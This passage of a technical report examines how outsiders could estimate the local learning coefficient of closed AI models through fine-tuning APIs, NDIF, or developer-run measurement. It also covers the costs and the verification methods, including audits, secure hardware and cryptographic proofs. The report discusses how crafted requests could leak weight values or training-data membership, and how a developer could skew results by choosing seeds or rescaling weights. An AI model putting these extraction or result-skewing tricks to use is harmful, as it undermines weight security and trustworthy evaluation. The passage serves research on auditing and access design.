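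OpenAI and Anthropic also run access programmes for academics, and *After the Award* (2026) lists several of them. *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) reports that OpenAI's Researcher Access Program subsidises the use of its models. A subsidy does not let anyone change the weights.

### Fine-tuning jobs

Fine-tuning changes a closed model's weights. A customer of OpenAI's *Fine Tuning* service supplies training data, and OpenAI trains a version of the model on that data. The customer can create, pause, resume or cancel a training job but can't control its individual steps, so they can't add Gaussian noise or pull the weights back toward their starting values. They also never learn how far each weight has moved.

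Training is already random because each step uses a random batch of examples, but this randomness doesn't spread the weights in the way the estimate requires. Suppose the model predicts its data correctly and is at a minimum, and one direction has curvature μ. The gradient from a single example then has variance μ in that direction. With learning rate α and batch size B, plain gradient descent spreads the weights with a variance of about α/(2B), whatever the curvature. The spread in that direction raises the average loss by half the curvature times this variance, or α·μ/(4B).

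Watching the loss during an ordinary training run would therefore at best measure the sum of the curvatures, like a fixed-noise flatness measure.

OpenAI is closing this service anyway. It stopped accepting new fine-tuning customers in May 2026, and existing customers can create jobs only until January 6, 2027. A customer in the thread *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform* noted that supervised fine-tuning was available only for variants of GPT-4.1. OpenAI plans to shut down GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and all their fine-tuned versions on January 14.

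### Tinker's training steps

Thinking Machines Lab's *Tinker* gives users control over individual training steps. The user writes the training loop and runs it on an ordinary computer, while the company's servers do the heavy computation. All the available models are open-weight. The company's *One Year of Tinker* (2026) lists models with 4 billion to a trillion weights, from families such as Qwen, DeepSeek, Kimi and GPT-OSS. One of the largest is the company's own *Inkling* (2026), which has 975 billion weights.

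Tinker does not train all of a model's weights. It uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes each weight matrix W₀ and adds a product of two thin matrices:

W = W₀ + s·B·A

Here s is a fixed scale, and training changes only A and B, which together form the adapter. If W₀ is 2,048 by 2,048 and the adapter has rank 8, then B is 2,048 by 8 and A is 8 by 2,048, so training adjusts 32,768 numbers instead of 4.2 million. Thinking Machines Lab wrote in earlier documentation that it expected to add full fine-tuning, but Tinker still trains only adapters.

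The calls in Tinker's *TrainingClient* cover much of what SGLD would need to sample A and B:

| Part of the estimator | Tinker's call | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on chosen text | `forward` | Nothing |
| Gradient step | `forward_backward`, then `optim_step` | A plain gradient step, since Tinker offers only the Adam optimizer |
| Pull towards the starting weights | Weight decay, a setting of `optim_step` | A pull towards any point other than zero |
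| Gaussian noise | None | The noise |
| Return to the start for a new chain | `load_state` | Nothing |

A user may be able to work around the second gap. Adam divides each weight's step by a running measure of its gradient's size plus a small constant, and Tinker lets users set that constant. If the servers accept such unusual settings, a user can make the constant much larger than any gradient and turn off Adam's averaging. Adam then divides every weight's step by nearly the same number, which results in a plain gradient step.

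Weight decay shrinks every adjustable weight towards zero, so it pulls the weights towards their starting values only if A and B both start at zero. LoRA training usually starts with random numbers in A and zeros in B. A trained adapter has nonzero values in both.

Adding the noise is the main obstacle. Tinker accepts custom loss functions, but they receive only log-probabilities, never the weights. A user could multiply each token's log-probability by a random number, but the custom function can't access the weights, so the resulting noise would be strongest in the steepest directions, like the noise from random batches, and absent in directions where the log-probabilities don't change. Without the weights, a custom loss also cannot penalize distance from w*.

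The Metropolis sampler would avoid gradients, but it requires setting the weights to chosen values before calling `forward`. Tinker's users can download a trained adapter, edit it and test it elsewhere, but the client has no call for uploading the edited adapter, and `load_state` takes only a path to weights saved on Tinker. Baseten offers a similar training service with nearly the same calls, including checkpoint downloads.

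Tinker can compute the loss and its gradient, but users cannot draw correct samples unless its servers also add noise to the adapter. That would be a small change to the software.

### What an adapter would measure

Even if the missing noise were added, sampling A and B would not give the original model's LLC, because an adapter allows far fewer changes to the weights than sampling all of them directly does.

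Suppose the loss for the same 2,048-by-2,048 matrix is the average squared change in its output, and its inputs vary in only k independent directions. If all the entries of the matrix can move, the data constrain 2,048·k of them (in suitable coordinates), so λ = 1,024·k. With a rank-8 adapter whose A is random and whose B is zero, if k is at least 8, the output stays the same only if B stays zero. The data then constrain all 2,048·8 entries of B, so λ = 8,192 regardless of k.

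If A and B both start at zero, the adapter is a two-layer linear network with layer widths of k, 8 and 2,048, and its target is the zero matrix. Aoyagi's formula gives λ = 4k for the two values of k below.

| What can move | λ when k = 100 | λ when k = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Every entry of the matrix | 102,400 | 1,024,000 |
| Rank-8 adapter, A random and B zero | 8,192 | 8,192 |
| Rank-8 adapter, A and B both zero | 400 | 4,000 |

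Within each column, the model computes exactly the same function in all three rows. With the usual starting values, the adapter hides a tenfold difference between the two matrices. A larger adapter would show part of that difference. At rank 128, the two values would be 102,400 and 131,072.

An adapter's own LLC could still interest someone studying what a model learned from fine-tuning, since the adapter holds everything that fine-tuning changed. But it would not be comparable with the published estimates for whole networks or attention heads.

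### Running code inside a hosted model

*NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Prakash and colleagues, 2024) describes the NNsight library, which lets researchers write an experiment in PyTorch, the standard software for neural networks, and send it to a remote server. NDIF runs the experiment there on a large open-weight model that many researchers share, so none of them needs hardware that can hold the model.

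The project's website, *NNsight and NDIF*, lists access to activations, gradients and model parameters. *NDIF resilient ecosystem*, a description of the service, also lists fine-tuning and says that researchers can modify a model's internals without having their own copy of the weights. Neither source establishes that a remote user may overwrite the weights. A service that shares one loaded copy among many users would have good reason to forbid this, because the noise one user added to the weights would spoil everyone else's experiments.

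For the estimator, this may not matter. NNsight can read the input h of a matrix W and change its output, so a researcher can imitate a displacement U by adding U·h, without touching the shared copy. The gradient is available too. If g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the matrix's output at one position in the text, then the gradient with respect to U is

Σ g·hᵀ

summed over all positions in the batch. The researcher's program can then update U with the full SGLD formula.

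In principle, NDIF supports every operation that a single SGLD step needs, at least for weight matrices, but long runs raise practical problems. A displacement of one Pythia-1B attention head is 8.4 megabytes at four bytes per number, so a Metropolis run with 3,000 evaluations would mean sending about 25 gigabytes. Since NNsight supports PyTorch's basic operations, a researcher could probably send a random seed and generate each displacement on the server instead. For a whole model, U would be as large as the model and would take a lot of memory on a shared machine.

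If a developer gave users as much access to a closed model as NDIF gives to its models, they could work out the secret weights from recorded inputs and outputs. NDIF does not have this problem because its models' weights are already public.

### Running the estimator locally

Researchers who can download a model have a simpler option in version 2.0 of *DevInterp* (Snell, Wind and colleagues, 2026), an open Python library that Timaeus created for this kind of work. One function runs the sampler and returns the LLC estimate, the loss at each step and a separate estimate for each chain. The user can supply a different loss function or restrict sampling to one layer, one attention head or one MLP block. These restrictions work for more than 85 types of model on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models.

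The example in the documentation uses nβ = 30 and four chains of 200 draws. These settings match the published experiments on small transformers, but they may not suit a larger model such as Pythia-1B.

Local work also requires enough memory. Unrestricted SGLD stores the current weights, the starting weights and the gradient. At two bytes per number, these take about 3 gigabytes for a model with half a billion weights and 6 terabytes for one with a trillion, which needs a large cluster. Restricting the sampler to one head removes most of the extra copies, but computing the loss still requires running the entire model.

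### Proposals for deeper access to closed models

For several years, researchers have asked for better access to closed models. Bucknall and Trager reviewed 66 papers on AI safety and interviewed 12 researchers. None of the 25 papers on interpretability (the study of how models work inside) relied on an API alone. Fourteen used models that the researchers or their employers had built, nine used open models and two used a mixture.

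Bucknall and Trager sorted the forms of access into five groups: sampling text, fine-tuning, inspecting internals, modifying internals, and obtaining other material such as training data. Their list covers everything the estimator needs, including gradients, changes to the weights and snapshots from training. They also observed that someone can modify part of a model without being able to see it, as an outsider would when choosing displacements from w* without ever seeing w*.

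They recommended that developers build "research APIs" with more information about models, access to output probabilities, fine-tuning, families of related models, and versions that stay available after newer ones come out. These core features do not include changes to individual weights. Keeping old versions available would matter for the LLC too, because nobody can repeat an estimate once the developer has retired the model. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) also found existing APIs too shallow and inflexible for much outside research.

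Stephen Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that outside auditors need more than the ability to query a model. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, a 2026 proposal by Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, including Casper, draws heavily on that argument. Black-box tests, which use only inputs and outputs, cover a tiny part of the possible inputs and have proved unreliable for finding hidden backdoors. These failures concern the detection of dangerous behaviour. LLC estimation needs weight access for a different reason, which is that even perfect knowledge of a model's outputs can leave its LLC undetermined.

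Charnock and colleagues define three levels of access. The estimator fits only the third:

- Black-box access covers queries and replies, and can include the model's written reasoning or earlier checkpoints.
- Grey-box access adds log-probabilities, some internal activations and fine-tuning on custom data.
- White-box access lets evaluators view and change activations, use gradients, and fine-tune with a loss function of their own.

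White-box access in this sense would be enough to run SGLD by the same method as on NDIF, if it covered the input and output of every matrix being sampled. Checkpoints appear only at the black-box level, where an evaluator can query earlier versions of the model. To follow λ̂ through training, the evaluator would need white-box access to each checkpoint.

Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, developers should give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, which the code does not define precisely. Charnock and colleagues think that black-box access currently meets the code's lowest standard, "best practice", and that white-box access falls into its category of more innovative methods. If they are right, a developer can comply with the code without allowing anything close to LLC estimation.

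### What outside evaluators have received

Evaluators who test models before release have had better access than ordinary customers, but mostly in forms that don't help estimate the LLC. Charnock and colleagues surveyed evaluations published up to January 2026 and found that outsiders often had only black-box access. Some could also read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before an answer. OpenAI assured METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that METR's findings did not contradict the company's own results.

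Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute also had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, whereas the European code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. A week might be enough to run the sampler many times, but users would still have to find suitable settings for an unfamiliar model, and published settings work poorly on other models.

### Why developers hold back

Researchers who study access say developers worry mainly about losing valuable secrets and enabling misuse. Bucknall and Trager attribute closed releases to both commercial concerns and fear of misuse. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a 2026 paper from the Royal United Services Institute (a British defence think tank), adds tampering and sets out which kinds of access carry which risks.

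Charnock and colleagues cite work that used log-probabilities to infer a model's hidden dimension, the length of the vectors it passes between layers. Activations and gradients reveal more, and in some cases an outsider can use them to reconstruct weights. A copy of the weights would let a competitor run the model for free or let an attacker remove its safeguards.

Outside evaluations also take up staff time, often just before a release, because someone at the company has to set up the access, supervise it and answer questions. Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage both problems with legal agreements, a dedicated contact person, and APIs that keep the weights on the company's own servers. They concede that the more ambitious tools for private access need to become more efficient before anyone can rely on them for large models.

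## Could a developer run the measurement and return only the result?

A developer could run the sampler on its own servers and return only the numbers. In this server-side measurement, an outsider specifies what to measure and how, and the developer's program repeatedly changes a private copy of the weights, which the outsider never sees. This is possible because λ̂ depends on the weights only through a list of losses. As of December 2026, no developer publicly offers server-side measurement.

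Some researchers would probably use this arrangement. In its 2025 job notice *Research Engineer*, Timaeus sought someone to scale experiments to models of about 100 billion weights. Timaeus has since merged with Resolution, a new AI safety organisation that has raised $160 million. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 445*, Resolution wants a head of operations whose duties include building stronger partnerships with leading AI companies.

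### The request and the reply

A request has to fix everything that the estimate depends on:

| Part of the request | Example |
|---|---|
| Checkpoint | A named version, with a hash of its weights (a short fingerprint that changes if any weight changes) |
| Component | One attention head in layer 40 |
| Data | A numbered list of passages from a public dataset |
| Loss | Divergence from the checkpoint's own predictions |
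| Sampler | The algorithm, ε, nβ, γ, the batch size and the units for displacements |
| Chains | Four chains of 500 steps, the number of steps to discard, and the random seeds |

*DevInterp* already provides much of the software, though developers would have to connect it to their own model code and spread the work over many GPUs.

The developer should return the average estimate, the estimate from each chain, the loss at every step and a few diagnostics. One is the size of the gradient at the starting weights, because a slope there could make λ̂ too low. The reply should also include how far the weights moved, relative to their typical size, and how much the model's predictions had changed by the end of each chain. Without these last two numbers, an outsider could not tell a local estimate from one like those on Pythia-1B, where the sampler had ruined the model.

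### What it would cost

Suppose the model uses 100 billion weights for each token. (Many large models have more weights in total but use only some of them at a time.) Each step processes 32 passages of 1,024 tokens, and there are four chains of 500 steps, so one estimate processes 65.5 million tokens. Computing the loss takes about two operations per weight per token, a multiplication and an addition, and the gradient takes about four more. The total is

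6 × 10¹¹ × 6.55 × 10⁷ ≈ 3.9 × 10¹⁹ operations

A GPU that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second would need 27 hours. At $3 per GPU-hour, that comes to about $80.

The assumed speed may be optimistic. Urdshals and colleagues report that one estimate for Pythia-6.9B took about 3.5 hours on an H200 GPU, using four chains of 100 steps with 32 passages of 2,048 tokens at each step. By the same rule, that is about 9 × 10¹³ operations per second, less than a quarter of the assumed speed. The next table gives the cost at both speeds.

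| Measurement | Estimates | GPU-hours at the assumed speed | GPU-hours at the Pythia speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One component at one checkpoint | 1 | 27 | 130 |
| The whole model at 10 checkpoints | 10 | 270 | 1,300 |
| 200 components at 10 checkpoints | 2,000 | 55,000 | 250,000 |
| 5,000 components at 10 checkpoints | 50,000 | 1.4 million | 6.3 million |

A model with 100 layers, each with 49 attention heads and an MLP block, would have 5,000 components. Measuring all of them at ten checkpoints would take as much computation as training the model on 3.3 trillion tokens. At the assumed speed, this would take a cluster of 10,000 GPUs about six days. A developer might do that once for its own research, but is unlikely to do it just to help outsiders.

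Restricting the sampler to one component takes less computation, because the program doesn't need gradients for the frozen weights and can stop working backwards through the network once it reaches the component. Averaged over components at all depths, this reduces the six operations to about three, which halves the computation for the survey.

### Sampling a model with nine billion weights

The closest precedent used a smaller model. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) sampled the weights of a reward model, a network that scores answers by how much people would like them. They had made it from Gemma 2 9B, an open model with nine billion weights. The sampler was RMSProp-preconditioned SGLD, with nβ = 300, γ = 50,000 and four chains of 3,000 steps. They saved the losses at every 30th step, for a total of 400 sampled settings of the weights.

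The project took about 2,000 hours on B200 GPUs, but little of that time was spent moving the weights. To measure the susceptibility of the model's expected loss on a benchmark to each piece of training data, the researchers needed the loss on each of 74,508 training examples at every sampled setting of the weights, or about 30 million evaluations. The 12,000 sampling steps used only 192,000 examples. If computing a gradient takes three times as much computation as computing a loss, the steps took about 2 per cent of the total, or roughly 40 GPU-hours.

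The samples contained information that helped correct the reward model's tendency to prefer long, heavily formatted answers. The researchers used the susceptibilities to reweight the training examples, then retrained the model. On test questions where the worse answer had the more elaborate style, accuracy rose from 42.4 to 56.6 per cent, averaged over five runs. Reweighting the examples by length alone did far worse.

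This shows that SGLD can run on a model of this size and produce a useful result. It is weaker evidence about the LLC. The researchers did not report an LLC estimate, although they could have calculated λ̂ from the same losses and a baseline. With γ/(nβ) at 167, an estimate from these runs would have missed most of the contribution from directions with curvature well below 167.

### Numerical precision

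Developers usually store the weights of large models in bf16, a 16-bit number format with only eight significant binary digits. Near 0.05, neighbouring bf16 numbers are 0.00024 apart. At the step size Lau and colleagues used for their largest networks, ε = 2 × 10⁻⁸, the noise at each step has a standard deviation of 0.00014.

A weight near 0.05 would therefore stay the same on about 62 per cent of steps and jump by at least 0.00024 on the rest. Rounding adds about a quarter to the variance of the noise, which inflates λ̂. The problem is worse for a weight of 0.6, where representable values are 0.0039 apart, so the noise practically never moves the weight.

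The gradient and the pull towards w* are often smaller than the noise. If the program adds them to the weights separately and rounds after each addition, they can disappear. In the Gemma runs, the settings imply noise of about 0.0001 per step at first and up to 0.001 later, while the typical pull stays near or below 0.0001. Rounding to bf16 would have erased most of that pull for weights of 0.05 or more.

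The program can avoid this rounding by keeping a separate copy of the weights in 32-bit numbers, which are about four billionths apart near 0.05. For a trillion-weight model, a full copy takes 4 terabytes. For a single component, the program can leave the bf16 weights W unchanged and store only the displacement U in 32 bits. It then computes W·h + U·h for each input h, so U is never rounded away by being added to the much larger W.

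Small errors in the loss matter too, since an error of 0.001 shifts λ̂ by 0.3 when nβ = 300. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that changing the batch size, the number of GPUs or the GPU version can change a model's responses significantly. The developer should therefore compute the baseline on the same hardware, with the same batch size and number format, as the chains.

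### Which loss suits a chat model?

Developers train a chat model first on ordinary text, then on example conversations and rewards. The later training moves the weights away from a minimum of the text loss. That loss would then have a slope at the final weights w*, so sampling with it could give a negative λ̂.

The best default for a closed chat model is probably the Kullback–Leibler divergence that Ji and colleagues used, whose gradient is zero at w*. It requires the original model's predictions on every batch. Recomputing them each time takes two more operations per weight per token, which raises the compute for one estimate from 27 to 36 GPU-hours.

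A version that needs less computation uses text sampled from the model's own unaltered probabilities. On such text, the ordinary next-token loss is lowest on average at w*, because no other predictions fit a model's output better than its own. The developer generates the text once and doesn't need a second copy of the model during sampling. If there is too little text, the loss still has a small slope at w* by chance.

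Both methods change the loss whenever the checkpoint changes, so a rise in λ̂ during training doesn't show that one fixed task constrains the weights more tightly. A single fixed loss, which Elliott and colleagues used to compare agents, would avoid this problem, but each model has to be at a local minimum of that loss. A chat model and the text model it came from are unlikely to both be at a local minimum of the same loss.

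The developer could also sample using the rewards from training, but each step would then need new answers from the model, which take much longer to generate than existing text takes to score. The reward may also be a trade secret. Training often stops before the reward reaches its maximum, so the reward could still have a slope at the trained weights.

### Tuning from outside

An outsider cannot expect the first request to work. Timaeus described LLC estimation as "more of an art than a science" in earlier documentation for its library. Settings that work for small models also do not work for large ones. In the Pythia experiments, Urdshals and colleagues lowered the step size from 10⁻³ for the model with 14 million weights to 3 × 10⁻⁶ for the one with 6.9 billion.

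Trying every combination of five step sizes, four values of nβ and three of γ takes 60 runs, or about 1,600 GPU-hours for one component. That is 60 times the compute needed for the estimate. In a large survey, tuning takes a much smaller share of the compute. Tuning on ten representative components would take 16,000 GPU-hours, about 1 per cent of the total for 5,000 components.

The server could do most of this automatically. It could stop a chain as soon as the loss overflows, and look for a range of step sizes over which λ̂ hardly changes. The outsider would still need to see the loss traces from the failed runs, because a rule that works on open models may fail on an unfamiliar one.

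### What the replies could leak

How much an outsider could learn about the weights depends on how much the server returns. An estimate rounded to three digits carries about 10 bits, so the full survey of 50,000 estimates would reveal at most about 60 kilobytes. A model with 100 billion weights takes up 200 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so nobody could reconstruct it from the estimates alone.

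Adding the loss at every step raises the total to about 400 megabytes. *DevInterp* also saves the loss on every token. For the full survey, those losses would fill 13 terabytes, far more than the model, and should stay on the developer's servers.

Even a few numbers can reveal something specific if the outsider chooses the request cleverly. Suppose part of a network computes a·b·x, where a and b are trained weights. The outsider asks for an estimate in which only b moves, with a squared loss and inputs of average squared size 1. The curvature in that direction is a². With nβ = γ, the quadratic formula gives

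λ̂ = a²/(2·(a² + 1))

A reply of 0.10 then means that a is 0.5 or −0.5, so each such request reveals the size of one weight. If the developer rounds λ̂ to two decimal places, the size must still be between 0.48 and 0.52, and further requests with other values of nβ would narrow the range.

The developer can block this by accepting only whole attention heads, MLP blocks or layers as components. It should also offer a short list of loss functions instead of running the outsider's code. In *DevInterp*, a custom loss function receives the model, so an outsider could write one that copies the weights into the loss values it returns.

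Random seeds need similar care because, with the Metropolis sampler, the outsider could use the seed and the record of accepted moves to work out every displacement. Each recorded loss would then show how the model responds to a known change in its weights. The developer can show the seeds only to an auditor.

Data can leak as well. Suppose an outsider sends two requests, each with a dataset of a thousand documents, and the datasets differ in only one document. If the replies give the baseline loss to four decimal places, the outsider can work out the difference between the two documents' losses to within 0.1. An unusually low loss suggests that a document was in the training data. An API that returned log-probabilities would reveal as much about the outsider's own text. The danger is greater if the service runs on the developer's private data, so outsiders should not be able to choose subsets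 of it.

Limiting precision and the number of requests would slow all these attacks, but it would also make the results harder to check. Rounding the baseline loss to two decimal places can by itself shift an outsider's own calculation of λ̂ by up to 0.15 at nβ = 30 and up to 1.5 at nβ = 300. Calculating λ̂ on the server from exact losses and rounding only the result would be better.

The estimate itself might be sensitive. Urdshals and colleagues suggest that later work on the LLC could show how far someone can compress a particular capability, and so help developers decide how to protect their weights. Presumably the same information would help a thief judge how small a useful stolen copy could be, though that danger is remote with present estimates.

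### Why should an outsider believe the number?

A developer could return a misleading estimate without falsifying anything, because the settings can change λ̂ by orders of magnitude. The simplest protection is to publish the whole request before the run, along with the seeds and a rule for discarding failed chains. Unless the seeds are fixed in advance, a developer could run the estimate 20 times with different seeds and report only the lowest result, which would on average be about 1.9 standard deviations too low. A developer who wants to keep the seeds secret can publish a hash of them instead.

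Published code and control models would catch honest mistakes. The server could run the same program on deep linear networks, for which Aoyagi's formula gives λ, and on an open model such as Pythia, which the outsider can also sample independently. A developer who wanted to cheat could still run the controls correctly and falsify only the result for its own model.

The program can also include a control in the measurement. It adds 1,000 dummy weights v to the model and ½·v² to the loss for each of them. With nβ = 30 and γ = 200, λ̂ should rise by 65. If it rises by much less, the chains are too short or the sampler has a fault. This checks the sampler only in directions with the chosen curvature, so a careful user would include dummy weights with several curvatures.

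A subtler trick is to rescale the weights. In the a·b·x example, the developer could multiply a by 10 and divide b by 10 before the run. The model's outputs and the true λ would stay the same, but if a was 1, the estimate for b would rise from 0.065 to 0.47 at nβ = 30 and γ = 200. Measuring each displacement relative to the typical weight in its matrix, as Ji and colleagues did, removes the effect of rescaling a whole matrix. Publishing a hash of the weights before anyone sends a request would stop the developer from preparing a special version afterwards.

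None of these measures proves that the developer ran the program on the right model. An auditor on the company's premises could confirm that the hash matches the model that customers use, watch the run and take away only the result. The auditor could also repeat the run, but small differences in rounding grow over hundreds of steps, so two runs with the same seed can give different estimates on different hardware. The comparison has to allow for the usual spread between chains.

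The auditor could use less computation by repeating only a random tenth of the steps. The developer saves the component's displacement before each step, and the auditor recomputes the chosen steps from those saved values. If the developer has falsified 20 of the 2,000 steps, the auditor has an 88 per cent chance of checking at least one. If the developer has falsified only one step, the chance is 10 per cent.

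### Secure hardware and cryptographic proof

Special hardware can do part of the auditor's job. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes trusted execution environments, which are isolated regions of a computer whose memory even the operating system cannot read. The processor hashes the code it loads into the region, then signs a report containing the hash and a fresh number supplied by the outsider. The number prevents anyone from presenting an old report as new. The outsider can trace the signature to the chip's manufacturer.

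*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) used this hardware to run safety benchmarks. The developer sends an encrypted model into the secure region, and the auditor sends encrypted code and test data. The region decrypts them, runs the test and publishes a single result, signed together with hashes of the model, the code and the data. Neither party sees what the other sent. An LLC request fits this design well because it also produces one number.

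The paper's prototype ran an eight-billion-weight Llama model in a secure region on ordinary processors, with 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. It produced 1.84 tokens per second, against 202 on an unprotected GPU. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, 48 times the GPU's $0.12. The paper gives a lower figure of 21.7 times, but according to the paper's prices, that figure compares unprotected processors with a GPU. The secure region multiplies the cost by another 2.2.

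Schnabl and colleagues expect GPUs with built-in protection to reduce the overhead to as little as fivefold. If the same ratios applied to sampling, one estimate would take the equivalent of about 140 GPU-hours with such GPUs and 1,300 with the prototype's hardware. However, they tested only inference, and their prototype rounded the weights to four bits each, which is far too coarse to represent the noise SGLD adds. When they wrote in June 2025, the protected mode also did not work across several GPUs, and a model with 100 billion weights would need at least two H200s, which have 141 gigabytes of memory each.

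Anyone relying on a signed result must still trust the hardware's manufacturer, and researchers have found ways to attack such hardware. Running the test on chips from several manufacturers would make a false result harder to produce, but a flaw in any one of them could expose the weights. The signature also does not show that the tested model is the one customers use. Schnabl and colleagues solve this by serving the model from a secure region too and signing every answer, which would add the overhead to every answer the developer serves to customers.

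A zero-knowledge proof is a mathematical certificate that a computation gave a certain result. It does not reveal the secret inputs, and it would not depend on the hardware. Some systems prove a model's outputs this way, but Schnabl and colleagues describe them as orders of magnitude slower than their own approach. A proof of an LLC estimate would have to cover every loss, gradient and weight update in 2,000 steps. Even if this made the computation only a thousand times slower, a single estimate would take 27,000 GPU-hours.
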